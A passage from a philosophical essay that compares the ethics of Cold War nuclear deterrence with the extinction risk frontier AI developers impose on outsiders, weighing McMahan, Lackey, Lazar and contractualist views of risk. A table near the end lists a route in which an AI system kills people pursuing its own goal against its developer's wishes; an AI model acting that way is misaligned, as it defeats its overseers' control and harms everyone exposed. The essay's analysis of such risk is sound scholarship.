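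But Lewis thinks actual deterrence does not work this way. Nobody in command after a nuclear attack could know that retaliation was useless. A counterattack might destroy missiles that the enemy had not yet fired, or might stop the war. So a commander can intend to judge, when the time comes, whether a counterattack is right, and to launch one only if it is. Lewis believes this intention is frightening enough to deter. Officers who intend anything worse are wrong to do so, because they create a danger that deterrence does not require.

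On this view, the conditional intention involved in deterrence is not wrongful. But uncertainty counts against retaliation as well as for it. The commander could not be sure a counterattack would achieve anything, but he could be nearly sure it would kill a great many people. Lewis describes most of those people as slaves of their government and victims of the same enemy.

### McMahan's objections

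McMahan presents defenders of the Deontologist's Argument with a dilemma over whether the ban on intending to use the weapons is absolute. If good enough consequences can override the ban, a supporter of deterrence can say that a wrongful intention is the lesser evil when it preserves peace and freedom. The deontologist can dispute the facts, but the argument is then about consequences, and the original objection does little to settle it.

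McMahan argues that if the ban is absolute, running a successful deterrent is as wrong as using the weapons. He assumes that the worse an act is, the stronger the excuse it needs. Murder is worse than lying, for example, so anything that would excuse a murder would also excuse a lie, but not the other way round. Nothing excuses breaking an absolute ban, so every breach is equally wrong. McMahan finds it absurd that the two acts should be equally wrong in themselves, even though he accepts that using the weapons would have worse results and show a more depraved character.

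He doubts that even the argument's supporters believe it, because they don't demand that deterrence stop at once, as anyone would if it were a massacre. The American bishops accepted deterrence only under strict conditions, but they did not call for immediate disarmament. The philosopher Barrie Paskins condemned deterrence but proposed deep cuts instead of abandoning it immediately. Paskins compared the West to a man who cannot abruptly end an affair because his mistress might kill herself.

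Dworkin replies that two acts can both be forbidden without being equally wrong. It is worse to fire a pistol loaded with six bullets at a baby than one loaded with five, but nothing justifies either. Dworkin seems right, and McMahan's reasoning is weak because he assumes that acts with the same excuses, or none, must be equally wrong. But an absolutist who accepts Dworkin's reply must still give up deterrence at once, whatever the consequences, and few of the critics were willing to say that.

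McMahan also offers two counterexamples. In the first, a hostile nuclear power threatens two small countries, Sinceria and Incertia. Sinceria's leaders have decided to retaliate if attacked. Incertia's leaders have read the Deontologist's Argument and have deliberately not decided whether to retaliate, though they know they might under pressure. The enemy senses their hesitation, so it is more likely to attack Incertia than Sinceria.

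The example works if this difference is large enough. Suppose that Sinceria has a 2% chance of being attacked and would retaliate in 95% of cases. The chance that it uses its weapons is 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. If Incertia has a 10% chance of being attacked and would retaliate in half of cases, its chance of using them is 5%. Incertia is more than twice as likely to kill millions of civilians, yet the Deontologist's Argument implies that only Sinceria is doing wrong.

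Kenny's version of the argument does better here. He condemns leaders who keep retaliation open as an option, as Incertia's leaders do, so he can object to both countries. But he still can't explain, from the leaders' states of mind alone, why Incertia's policy might be worse.

In the other counterexample, a head of state has sole control of a country's weapons and is certain never to use them. An enemy will probably attack and kill millions if she disarms, but the chance of an attack is negligible if she pretends that she would retaliate. To keep the secret, she has to deceive her own officers, who intend to fire if she gives the order. The policy depends on this conditional intention, so the Deontologist's Argument implies that the policy is wrong. McMahan thinks that she has a duty to bluff, since this would save millions and she will never give the order.

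One could reply that the leader intends nothing wrong and that the officers are responsible for their own intentions. McMahan points out that voters in a democracy could then excuse themselves in the same way, since they too would only be causing other people to have the intention.

Dworkin defends the leader by arguing that she is not willing to injure the innocent and does not use a risk to them for her own ends. He adds that the officers intend only to obey orders, not to retaliate. This second point is hard to accept, because a submarine officer knows which order he is training to obey. It would also excuse officers whose president was not bluffing. Kenny could not make this point, because he locates the wrong in the readiness of people like these officers.

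McMahan concludes that deterrence is wrong because it risks doing something terrible, not because of the intention. His cases do show that intention cannot be the whole objection. But they all change the level of risk, whereas Dworkin keeps the risk the same and changes the intention. One can consistently accept both sets of judgments, holding that risk matters a great deal and that being a target makes it worse.

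### Civilians as hostages

A separate objection is that deterrence holds civilians hostage. The theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend on which nobody died on the roads because every driver had a baby tied to his front bumper. The system would work perfectly, but it would still be wrong because it uses the babies to control the drivers. In 1985 the philosopher Steven Lee similarly treated deterrence as hostage-holding, in which a government threatens innocent civilians to control what their leaders do.

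This objection does not depend on whether anybody would really retaliate. A kidnapper who would never harm his captive has still taken a hostage.

Walzer replied in *Just and Unjust Wars* that the babies tied to bumpers in Ramsey's analogy suffer, but the supposed hostages of deterrence live ordinary lives. Nobody confines or injures them. A civilian in Leningrad goes to work, marries and takes holidays, and may not think about American missiles for months. Walzer concluded that we cannot condemn deterrence for what it does to its hostages.

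He is right that captivity is much of what makes ordinary hostage-taking wrong. McMahan mentions people whom the nuclear threat damages psychologically, but they are presumably a minority. But people can be used without ever noticing it. Suppose a blackmailer puts a bomb under a family's house and tells only the father's employer. The family's life goes on as before, but the blackmailer is using their lives as leverage, and they would have good reason to be angry if they found out.

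Walzer still thought that the threat itself was immoral. David Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* describes Walzer's approval of deterrence as reluctant. Walzer's reason for accepting deterrence was that we threaten a great evil in order not to do it, and that the threat seems defensible by comparison. McMahan finds this puzzling, since a state that gave up its weapons could not use them at all.

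### Applying the test to the three people

The doctrine of double effect helps compare the two policies more exactly. In its usual form, it permits a seriously harmful act only if the act is not otherwise wrong, the agent does not want the harm for its own sake, the harm is not the means to the good result, and the good result is important enough to outweigh the harm.

American officials said that they did not target the Soviet population as such. The shipyards near the Leningrad civilian's home were a military target, and a strike on them would succeed just as well if she survived. If we consider only the strike, her death might be a side effect. But deterrence is a policy of preventing attacks through fear, so we also need to ask whether it would have worked as well if no Soviet civilian could be hurt. Lewis thinks the Soviet government would have been afraid of losing its weapons even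 if it lost nothing else, but it would surely have been more afraid of losing its cities as well.

Ramsey, who defended some forms of deterrence, hoped that a state could aim only at military targets and rely on the prospect of unintended civilian deaths to deter its enemy. Walzer objected that a strategist who relies on those deaths can hardly call them collateral. Even if a missile was aimed at a Leningrad shipyard, deterrence worked at least partly through the danger to civilians nearby.

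By contrast, the danger to the Nigerian farmer of 1985 contributed nothing to deterrence. If a miracle had protected every neutral country from cold and hunger, Soviet leaders would have been just as afraid of American missiles. Nuclear winter might have given them another reason not to attack, but only because the Soviet Union would freeze too.

The farmer of 2026 is like him in this respect. If AI could not kill her, frontier developers could still pursue the same products and discoveries, and would have fewer problems. Unlike the owner of the autoretaliator, who has to keep civilians in danger, they do not have to keep her in danger, and they would presumably welcome a cheap way to remove the risk. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking killing, as when someone speeds to hospital with a sick passenger, from risking deliberately killing, as when a gentle young man joins a violent gang.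 A developer who knows about the extinction risk is more like the speeding driver, while a state that trains its officers to retaliate is more like the young man.

One possible exception is a government that keeps an uncontrollable AI system in reserve and threatens to release it if attacked. That government would be using the danger to everyone as a means, and both the farmer and its own citizens would be its hostages. Ordinary commercial development does not involve a threat like this.

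Some people define intention more broadly. McMahan quotes *The Church and the Bomb*, a 1982 British church report, which held that when an army chooses nuclear weapons for a battlefield near civilians, the civilians' deaths are part of its aim. On this view, a state that knowingly started a war that would starve Nigeria might also intend the famine, and the two victims of 1985 would differ less. But the argument would be hard to extend to developers who believe their systems will probably not kill anyone, because the report was about weapons whose normal use causes the deaths.

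The difference in intent therefore separates AI development from what deterrence did to the Leningrad civilian, but not from what it did to the Nigerian. If only the civilian had a complaint, the precedent does not carry over to AI. If the Nigerian also had one, it must rest on something other than anyone's aims, and the farmer in 2026 may have a complaint on the same grounds.

Dworkin accepts that his view would permit the bounce-back shield even if it deflected missiles onto Switzerland, because the Swiss are no more innocent than the civilians of the aggressor nation and their deaths are not part of the plan. Many readers will think that the Swiss have a strong complaint against a neighbour who saves itself in this way, and those readers should doubt that intention is all that matters. An AI developer who creates a new danger also cannot offer the neighbour's defence that it is deflecting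 an attack someone else began.

### The proportionality condition

A policy can be impermissible under double effect even if the harm it causes is unintended. As Seth Lazar (2017) explains in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, Walzer holds that unintended harm to noncombatants must be proportionate to the military objective it secures. Because proportionality depends on expected harm, a small chance of an enormous harm can weigh as much as a certain but smaller one.

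Suppose everyone outside the five nuclear states in 1985 faced the 7.3% risk worked out for the farmer. For 3.27 billion people, that is about 240 million expected deaths. If AI has a 3% chance of killing all of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, the expected number is about 246 million. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is about 31 million. These figures leave out what would have happened without the policy, but an unintended risk this large still needs a very substantial benefit to justify it. A company's profits would clearly not be enough, so the company's defenders have to appeal to how AI might benefit other people.

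Walzer thought that even this version of double effect was too easy on soldiers. He argued that, besides not intending to kill civilians, soldiers must try to reduce the danger to them and accept some sacrifice in doing so. His rule was for soldiers in battle, but it seems reasonable to ask the same of anyone who endangers people for their own project. Suppose a developer could halve the risk from a new system by testing it for another year, but releases it now to keep its customers. The developer does not intend anyone's death, but it has not made the sacrifice that Walzer's rule requires.

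## Check whether exposure to risk is itself a wrong

People can be guilty of murder without meaning to kill anyone, if they act with reckless disregard for life. Kenny used this rule from criminal law against nuclear strikes that would kill far too many civilians as a side effect. In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence* (1986), a review of Kenny's book, Lackey accepted the argument but denied that it covers every dangerous act. For example, using a small battlefield weapon makes an all-out nuclear war more likely, and an all-out war would be murderous, but it does not follow that using the small weapon is murder. A critic who absolutely forbids only such things as murder therefore has no argument, on his own terms, against acts that merely raise the chance of mass death, unless he can explain what is wrong with the risk. Lackey had tried to explain this a year earlier, in *Immoral Risks*.

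### Lackey's argument

Lackey's utilitarian case against deterrence depended on a ratio. He estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a disarmed United States. If so, deterrence saves lives only if it makes nuclear war more than fifteen times less likely, and Lackey did not believe that it did. *Immoral Risks* takes a different approach, which does not rest on the total number of deaths. It also needs no premise about what leaders intend. One can reconstruct the argument from the ideas he draws on:

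1. Deterrence exposes people in countries without nuclear weapons to a serious risk of death.
2. It is wrong to expose people to a serious risk unless the risk is fair to them.
3. Deterrence lacks the features that make everyday risks fair.
4. So deterrence wrongs these people, whatever anyone intends.

The first premise is empirical, and the second is hard to deny while "fair" is undefined. The dispute is mostly about the third. Lackey draws on the work of Robert Nozick, George Fletcher and Charles Fried, and compares deterrence with driving.

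Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) treats rights as limits on what one person may do to another, however much good crossing them would do. But Nozick saw that a right not to be killed doesn't settle whether I may do something that only might kill you. He considered a rule that an act violates a right when the chance of harm passes some threshold, with a lower threshold for worse harms, but found difficulties with it. He thought risk was a serious problem for any theory of natural rights. Lackey's second premise needs a solution to this problem, or at least a way to tell fair risks from unfair ones.

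In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that courts should decide who pays for accidental injuries by looking at how much risk each party imposed on the other. Two pilots who fly in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so if their planes collide and neither was careless, neither owes the other anything. But a pilot who crashes into a house should pay the owner, who never endangered him. Under the rival approach, whether the pilot pays depends on whether his conduct was reasonable, given its good and bad effects on everyone. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986), Fletcher traced his own approach to Kantian principles and the rival one to utilitarian criteria.

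Lackey takes Fletcher to mean that a fair risk is essentially a reciprocal one. A country without nuclear weapons cannot impose a similar risk on the nuclear states, and Lackey adds that those states do everything they can to keep it that way. The Nigerian farmer of 1985 was in the same position as the homeowner under the flight path, exposed to a risk he could not impose in return.

But Fletcher was writing about who should pay after an accident, and he did not think people had to stop flying over houses. To turn Fletcher's rule into a prohibition, Lackey must add that nobody could be relied on to pay the farmer if a nuclear war ruined his harvest.

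Fried's *An Anatomy of Value* (1970) explains everyday risks with a "risk pool", a budget of danger that people share. A commuter draws on the pool when she drives to work and contributes to it by accepting the risk from other people's driving. Lackey considers what the United States might have contributed in return for the danger it creates. He rejects as frivolous the answer that it refrained from preventive war, which by his account it contemplated against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954 and against China in 1964. He says the main reasons for holding back were military, and that even restraint for moral reasons would not count as a contribution, just as a driver who stays sober is only doing his duty.

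### The comparison with driving

Defenders of deterrence can say that everybody accepts some risk of death from strangers, most obviously on the roads. Lackey replies that if a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States and American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, the drivers would need 10,000 years to kill as many. So deterrence is no more deadly than driving only if it can last 10,000 years without such a catastrophe. Lackey doubts that anyone can honestly believe it can, given how often nations have behaved irrationally.

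The calculation compares total deaths, but the two groups of potential victims differ greatly in size. About 234 million people lived in the United States in 1985, and about 4.66 billion lived elsewhere. An American's yearly chance of being killed by a driver was therefore about 1 in 11,700, while a foreigner's chance of dying in Lackey's nuclear winter, if it happened, was about 1 in 23. Dividing 11,700 by 23 gives roughly 500, so deterrence was as dangerous to each foreigner as drivers were to each American if a nuclear winter happened once in 500 years, rather than the once in 10,000 years that comparing total deaths gives.

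The difference matters because estimates of the danger fall near the lower figure. If the yearly chance of a nuclear winter was 0.5%, a foreigner's risk was about two and a half times the risk from driving, and if the chance was 0.1%, it was about half the risk from driving. A nonconsequentialist who refuses to add up different people's complaints has to compare the risks to each person, and on that basis deterrence may have been no more dangerous than driving.

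Lackey could reply that even an equal risk would not be equally fair. Most Americans who face danger from drivers also drive, ride in cars or buy things that came by road, and they can vote for lower speed limits. The Nigerian farmer had no such connection with the American missile force, although a defender of deterrence will say that he benefited from the peace it kept.

### The lottery of 100 people

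People tolerate deterrence more easily than a massacre partly because deterrence will probably kill nobody. Lackey tries to undermine this reason with an example. A dictator holds 100 prisoners and offers them two options. In the first, he puts all their names in a hat, draws one and executes that person. In the second, he draws a number from 0 to 99 and executes all 100 prisoners if it is 54. Each prisoner has a 1% chance of dying either way. Lackey says the prisoners have little prudential reason to prefer one option over the other.

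If the options are morally equivalent too, we can convert a risk to a whole population into a number of certain deaths. A policy with a 1% chance of killing all 3.27 billion people outside the nuclear states in 1985 would be as bad as one that was certain to kill 32.7 million of them, chosen at random. Nobody would defend the second policy as a way to keep the peace, so anyone who accepts the first must find a morally important difference between them.

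Ex ante contractualists favour the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim, as Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. They cannot distinguish the two lotteries by the size of anyone's complaint, because in both, every prisoner can complain of a 1% risk of death and nobody can complain of anything worse. The number of prisoners also makes no difference, because only the strongest claim counts.

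Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is the best-known defence of this approach. Frick imagines a million children who will die of a virus unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first would save every child but leave each with a limp. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. A parent might well choose the second vaccine for an only child, and Frick thinks we can justify it to every child on the same grounds, although about a thousand of them will die.

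An ex post contractualist judges a policy by what happens to people in the end. A thousand dead children have much stronger complaints than any child with a limp, so the first vaccine is better. In the lottery, the dictator's first option is certain to leave someone with the complaint of having lost her life, while the second has a 99% chance of leaving no one with that complaint. An ex post contractualist who takes account of this probability will think the first option worse.

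People who judge more directly by outcomes also disagree. Both lotteries have an expected death toll of one, so someone who only counts expected deaths will treat them alike. Someone who thinks losing a whole community is worse than losing the same number of people from different communities will prefer the first lottery, which always leaves 99 survivors. If the prisoners were the last people on Earth, McMahan's reasons for caring about future generations would also count heavily against the second.

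| View | First option: one prisoner certainly dies | Second option: 1% chance that all die | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante contractualism | Each has a complaint about a 1% risk | Each has a complaint about a 1% risk | Neither |
| Ex post contractualism, taking account of the chance that anybody dies | Somebody certainly has the complaint of a person killed | A 1% chance that anybody has that complaint | First |
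| Counting expected deaths | One | One | Neither |
| Giving extra weight to the loss of everyone | 99 people always survive | A 1% chance that nobody survives | Second |

So Lackey's conversion of risks into certain deaths is more controversial than it looks. Anyone who uses it against AI developers must accept a view in the first or third row of the table, and on both views human extinction is no worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

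### Problems for ex ante contractualism

Ex ante contractualists have trouble with information about who will die. Suppose the dictator has drawn a name in the first lottery, and a guard looks at the slip and sees that it is Anna's. On their view, Anna now has a much stronger complaint because she faces certain death, although the dictator's plan has not changed. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that such views treat irrelevant facts about identity as morally significant, and that they allow objectionable rules. For example, if we were all equally likely to need a transplant, a rule of killing one healthy person at random to save five others could improve everyone's chances of survival, but most people would still reject it.

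The difficulty about identity mostly disappears when a catastrophe would kill everyone. In the second lottery, the prisoners all live or die together, so the guard could find out whether they will die, but not which of them will. Likewise, a developer whose system might cause extinction cannot learn that the Nigerian farmer of 2026 will die while others survive. Ex ante contractualism is therefore unusually easy to apply to universal risk, even if the result is hard to believe.

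Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes measuring complaints by objective risk, which depends on how the world is, instead of epistemic risk, which depends on what we know. If someone has dealt you a card face down from a shuffled deck, the chance that it is the ace of spades is 1 in 52 as far as you know, but the objective chance is already either 0 or 1.

The distinction could matter a great deal for AI. Whether a certain way of training advanced systems produces ones that humans cannot control may already be a settled fact that nobody has discovered. A 3% estimate of the risk would then mainly reflect our ignorance. The objective risk of using that method might be close to zero or very high, so on Steuwer's view everyone would have either almost no complaint or an extremely strong one, and nobody could yet tell which. The risk of nuclear war seems to depend more on chance,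 since it comes from future crises, mistakes and false alarms. But this is a difference of degree, because the danger from AI also depends on decisions people haven't made yet.

Ex post contractualism has its own problem, which is that it seems to prohibit everyday activities such as driving. In a large country, driving is practically certain to kill somebody this year, and the victim's complaint seems to outweigh any one driver's convenience. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as viable but accepts that it must address its apparent prohibition of many valuable activities. If its supporters discount complaints according to how likely it is that anyone dies, then, oddly, a 3% chance of human extinction gets a 97% discount, while the certainty that a few people will die on the roads gets none. If they don't discount complaints, they must object to anything that might conceivably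 kill someone.

*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John 2014) discusses public health cases in which helping the greatest number can conflict with helping those at most risk. John seems right to think that ex ante contractualism captures many of our intuitions about such cases, though perhaps not all, and identifies considerations that any ethics of risk must include. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under.

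### Would a right against risk forbid ordinary life?

Almost everything we do carries some chance of killing somebody. A cook who lights a gas stove slightly endangers the family next door. If people have a right not to be put at risk, cooking seems to violate it. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, presents this problem as one half of a dilemma. If any risk of breaking a moral rule makes an act wrong, nothing is permissible, but if only the certainty of breaking it does, everything is permissible, because we are never quite certain what our actions will do.

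In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) nonetheless defends what he calls the Risk Thesis, that people have a right against all risk of harm. He argues that the objection assumes that rights are absolute, which we should reject anyway. Suppose you are away on holiday and I will die without a little of a drug that you keep at home. I may take it, but I owe you compensation afterwards, which suggests that I infringed your right even though I did nothing wrong. McCarthy takes this view of rights from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who holds that an infringement is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person whose right is infringed.

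McCarthy then measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A 10% chance of a ten-unit harm is as great a burden as a 1% chance of a hundred-unit harm, or a certain harm of one unit. The greater the burden, the more good is needed to justify the risk. Very little good is enough to justify lighting a stove, but only an emergency justifies speeding. McCarthy thinks that in normal circumstances no amount of good would justify exposing someone to a high level of radiation without her consent.

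Nozick and Thomson both discussed an example that seems to show that more matters than the size of a risk and the good it does. Each Sunday I drive in the country for pleasure and expose Jones, who lives by the road, to a one in a million chance of death. Now suppose I get the same pleasure from playing Russian roulette on Jones with a million-chamber gun and one bullet. The roulette seems much worse. McCarthy answers that a theory of rights can also take account of intentions. This fits Dworkin's examples, in which being a target makes an equal risk harder to justify.

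Thomson rejected the Risk Thesis, partly because she thought it strange that a person could infringe somebody's rights just by driving past. An alternative is that we have a right only against high risks. McCarthy reports that Thomson suggested this and then rejected it, and he rejects it for his own reasons. Suppose Smith wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour will face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a 1 in a million risk. If the first risk counts as high and the second does not, Smith infringes a right only by using the pond, even though using the river is likely to kill about one person and using the pond will very probably kill nobody.

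McCarthy thinks the claims of the million people somehow combine. He admits nobody has a satisfactory theory of how rights add up, and strict contractualists deny that complaints add up at all. But his example shows why a threshold is a poor way to protect a large population. A threshold would also be easy to evade. Suppose AI development has a 3% chance of causing extinction and 10,000 separate decisions contribute equally to this risk. Each decision adds about 3 in a million, which is below the threshold in the example, so nobody who makes one infringes anyone's right.

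Tenenbaum grants that probabilities matter but objects to multiplying them by values, a practice he argues belongs to consequentialism. In his example, a farmer could save days of travel by driving a truck across fields where children often play unseen. The farmer may not do this just to sell his wheat. If the truck is carrying food to a famine, Tenenbaum thinks the farmer must cross during the harvest, when a strict rule keeps the children away, but still may not cross while they are on holiday and likely to be in the fields. Tenenbaum explains the difference by saying that risk changes what kind of act the farmer performs.

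His approach avoids the suspicion that any risk becomes acceptable if someone promises a large enough benefit, which is a real worry when developers predict that AI will end poverty and disease. But it gives less guidance than McCarthy's about which risks are acceptable. We would need to decide whether releasing a frontier model is more like crossing the fields in the holidays or during the harvest, which depends on how likely the harm is.

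### Risks that come to nothing

No nuclear war happened between 1985 and the end of the Cold War. Suppose the Nigerian farmer lived to be ninety and never heard of nuclear winter. Philosophers disagree over whether deterrence wronged him.

Thomson's objection to the Risk Thesis on grounds of compensation suggests that a risk infringes no right if the harm never happens. If I infringe your right, I normally owe you something. But a driver who passes you safely owes you nothing, so it seems that he infringed no right. McCarthy replies that you can compensate a person for a risk either by paying her for bearing it or by guaranteeing to make up for the harm if it happens. If she can rely on the guarantee, she is no worse off than if there had been no risk. McCarthy calls the rule that requires such a guarantee the Natural Lottery Rule, and prefers it in most cases because it involves far fewer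 payments and nobody has to work out the probability of harm.

By this standard, nobody compensated the farmer. No nuclear state had promised to support him through a nuclear winter, and a state destroyed in the war could not have kept such a promise. On McCarthy's view, deterrence infringed the farmer's right, and it was wrong unless it did enough good to justify the risk. His view applies even though the farmer did not suffer the harm, because McCarthy judges acts by their expected consequences, not their actual ones.

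A guarantee of compensation is worthless against human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Only paying people directly for bearing the risk could work. Suppose ten dollars is fair compensation for a one in a million chance of death. A 3% risk is 30,000 times as large, so fair compensation would be $300,000 per person, or about $2,500 trillion for the whole world, which is roughly twenty times what the world produces in a year. Even a 0.38% risk would require about $310 trillion.

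Ex ante contractualists may not be able to demand these payments. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that they cannot explain why people harmed by risky but useful practices should receive compensation. If a policy was fair to someone because her prospects were good, later bad luck does not obviously give her a claim.

*Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) gives two reasons, independent of compensation, against imposing risks. The first is respect. A demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building for a minor commercial gain although she thinks there is an 80% chance that someone is inside. Her choice shows that she values avoiding an innocent death at no more than 1.25 times the gain, since she accepts an 80% chance of causing one to get it. If she had thought the chance was only 1%, she could have valued avoiding the death at up to 100 times the gain and still made the same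 choice.

Lazar's second reason is security, which he thinks we have only if we would avoid wrongful harm across a range of situations, including ones in which we are unlucky. A person who escapes harm only by luck has less control over her life. She also lacks other people's concern, which is good in itself to have. Nuclear war never harmed the farmer who lived to ninety, but on this view his survival depended too much on how well strangers managed their crises.

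Lazar mainly discusses cases where the harm happens, and he argues that killing someone is a graver wrong if the death was more likely beforehand. But his reasons also apply when the harm does not happen. This matters more for extinction than for most harms, because if only actual deaths can wrong people, nobody has been wronged while there is still time to stop, and nobody is alive to complain afterward. Someone who shares Thomson's doubts can still say that causing extinction would be terribly wrong and that we should take care to avoid it, but not that developers are wronging the farmer now merely by putting her at risk.

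### Applying Lackey's premises to AI

The first premise, applied to AI, is that its development exposes people outside the frontier developers to a serious risk of death. If the specialists' median forecast of 3% by 2100 is right, the Nigerian farmer of 2026 faces a risk 3,000 times as large as the one McCarthy counted as high. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% would still make it 380 times as large. A person who rejects both figures and puts the risk near one in a billion can reasonably deny that it is serious.

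Spread evenly over 78 years, a 3% risk from AI is about 1 in 2,600 a year, four and a half times the risk that American drivers imposed on each American in Lackey's example. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 1 in 20,500 a year, a little over half the driving risk. A contractualist who accepts that estimate and considers only the size of each person's risk could therefore find AI less objectionable than driving. Someone who adds up expected deaths could not, because the same estimate implies 31 million expected deaths, or about 400,000 a year.

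The second premise is that a serious risk must be fair to the people who bear it. This is a general moral claim, so it applies to AI if it applies to deterrence. The third premise is that the features that make everyday risks fair are missing.

Fried's risk pool does very little to justify the risks AI developers impose, because a shared pool makes sense only if others could draw on it to a similar extent. If a hundred projects each imposed an independent 3% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving all of them would be 0.97^100, or less than 5%, so a few companies can take such risks only because almost no one else does.

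Developers might answer that their safety work contributes to the pool. Lackey's remark about the sober driver applies to some of this work, since a company that tests its own model before release is doing what anyone who builds something dangerous ought to do. But if the company discovers a method that makes other companies' systems safer and gives it away, it has reduced a danger it did not create. This looks more like a real contribution, though it would have to be large to balance a 3% risk to everybody.

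### Reciprocity when only a few firms can impose the risk

Under deterrence, the superpowers endangered each other to a similar degree. Frontier developers also endanger each other, since any one of them might cause human extinction, which would kill all the others' employees. If fairness required reciprocity only between the organisations that create the danger, neither case would be unfair. But reciprocity fails for third parties in both cases, because the Leningrad civilian threatened nobody and neither farmer could impose a comparable risk on anyone.

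Lackey's complaint that nuclear states try to keep others from reciprocating is weaker for AI. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips and some companies keep their best models private, but other companies publish models that anyone can download and modify. To build a dangerous system one day, the farmer's country would mainly need money and computing power. To build nuclear weapons in 1985, it would also have had to overcome the determined opposition of every nuclear state.

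But she would probably be no better off if it could. Giving every country nuclear weapons would make the risk reciprocal but would probably make everyone less safe. Similarly, a hundred new frontier developers in neutral countries would give the farmer's neighbours a share in imposing the risk, but would also raise her own chance of dying. If reciprocity made a risk fair, she should then have no complaint, yet she seems to have one against more people than before.

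Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling rationale in fairness, standing or causation for why reciprocity matters. He argues that other considerations override it, namely how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. Like Fletcher, he is writing about compensation, but his criteria apply easily to Lackey's argument. The farmer of 1985 could not avoid a nuclear winter and the farmer of 2026 cannot avoid extinction, but the states and companies that create these risks could reduce them. Lackey's third premise can therefore hold without Fletcher's rule, provided that the benefits do not go mainly to the people at risk.

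### Whether it matters that developers endanger themselves

An executive who builds a system that might kill everyone has no protection from it, unlike a leader with a nuclear shelter. This makes it harder to accuse him of treating the farmer's life as worth less than his own, because he exposes both to the same danger.

But Lazar's test compares the value of a life with the value of the project, so treating everyone equally is not enough to pass it. Someone who goes ahead with a 3% chance of extinction shows that he values avoiding extinction at no more than about 33 times what he expects to gain. If the gain is his company's lead over a rival, he sets far too low a value on everyone, including himself. People are usually free to gamble with their own lives, but that does not entitle them to gamble with anyone else's. If a ferry captain races through ice to win a bet, his passengers can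 object even though he may drown with them.

The executive may believe that AI will make the farmer's life far better. Lazar considers a version of the demolition case in which Allie thinks she is sending the man in the building to heaven, and argues that she still fails to respect him. The executive is in a better position than Allie, because the benefits he hopes for would come in this life and the farmer might really enjoy them. But the executive and the farmer face the same risk for very different prospects. If AI goes well, he may become one of the richest and most powerful people in history, while she may get cheaper medicine, or may lose her market to automated farms. His willingness to take the gamble is some evidence that it is good for him, but much weaker evidence that it is good for her.

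## Check who would cause the deaths

Lackey's objection applies to anyone who endangers other people, whatever the source of the danger. McMahan's is narrower because it concerns the risk that people will themselves do something terribly wrong. A president might one day order a massacre, but no frontier developer plans under any conditions to kill everyone, so McMahan's objection may not apply to AI at all.

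### McMahan's replacement argument

Having rejected the Deontologist's Argument, McMahan offered another in its place, which keeps the first premise:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a state must threaten if it wants to deter.
2. Other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do. It is also wrong to support a policy that carries a risk of wrongdoing, especially one that lets others do wrong in one's name or with one's authorization.
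3. Any policy of deterrence that citizens of a democracy could support carries a risk that somebody will use nuclear weapons with their authorization.
4. So, other things being equal, it is wrong for citizens of a democracy to support deterrence.

The second premise treats a person's own future choice as a risk, which can sound confused because the choice is up to them. McMahan answers that some people risk becoming aggressive when they drink, and that a man with a violent temper risks killing someone when he buys a gun. If he shoots, he will do it deliberately, but when he buys the gun he may already know himself well enough to see that he might. In the same way, McMahan argues, a state that builds a huge arsenal purely to deter attack normally risks committing genocide.

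The argument depends on who would cause the deaths, as well as on how likely they are. Suppose that keeping an arsenal gives a state a 1% chance of massacring foreign civilians, but lowers the chance that a rival commits a massacre from 5% to 2%. The total chance of a massacre falls from 5% to about 3%, but the argument still counts against keeping the arsenal because the state might then commit a massacre itself. McMahan thinks we should also try to stop others from using nuclear weapons, but he says this is a separate requirement.

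Unlike the Deontologist's Argument, this argument does not favour Incertia's undecided leaders over Sinceria's resolute ones. But it implies that it is permissible for a leader who is certain she will never fire to run a deterrent based on a bluff, but wrong for her citizens to support it. McMahan calls this paradoxical. A natural explanation is that a risk depends on what people know, and she knows she is bluffing while her citizens do not.

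### Four routes to catastrophe

The argument depends on who would do the killing, and this differs from one kind of catastrophe to another.

| Route | In nuclear war | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's order | A president retaliates against cities | A ruler uses an AI system to make and release a plague |
| A successor's order | A later president fires weapons that an earlier one kept only as a bluff | New owners, or a government, seize a system and use it as a weapon |
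| A false alarm or accident | A commander retaliates against an attack that never happened, or a bomb goes off by mistake | A company releases a lethal system because a faulty test showed that it was safe |
| An act by an artificial system that no person ordered | An automatic launch system fires by itself | A system kills people in pursuit of some goal, against its developer's wishes |

McMahan mainly had the first route in mind. He excludes the second by stipulating, in his example of the bluffing leader, that the country will hold a referendum on deterrence when she leaves office and that her own policy will not affect the result. Real arsenals outlast the people who build them. If each of ten presidents has a 1% chance of ordering a massacre, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%. So a president may be wrong to hand the weapons on even if she trusts herself completely never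 to give that order.

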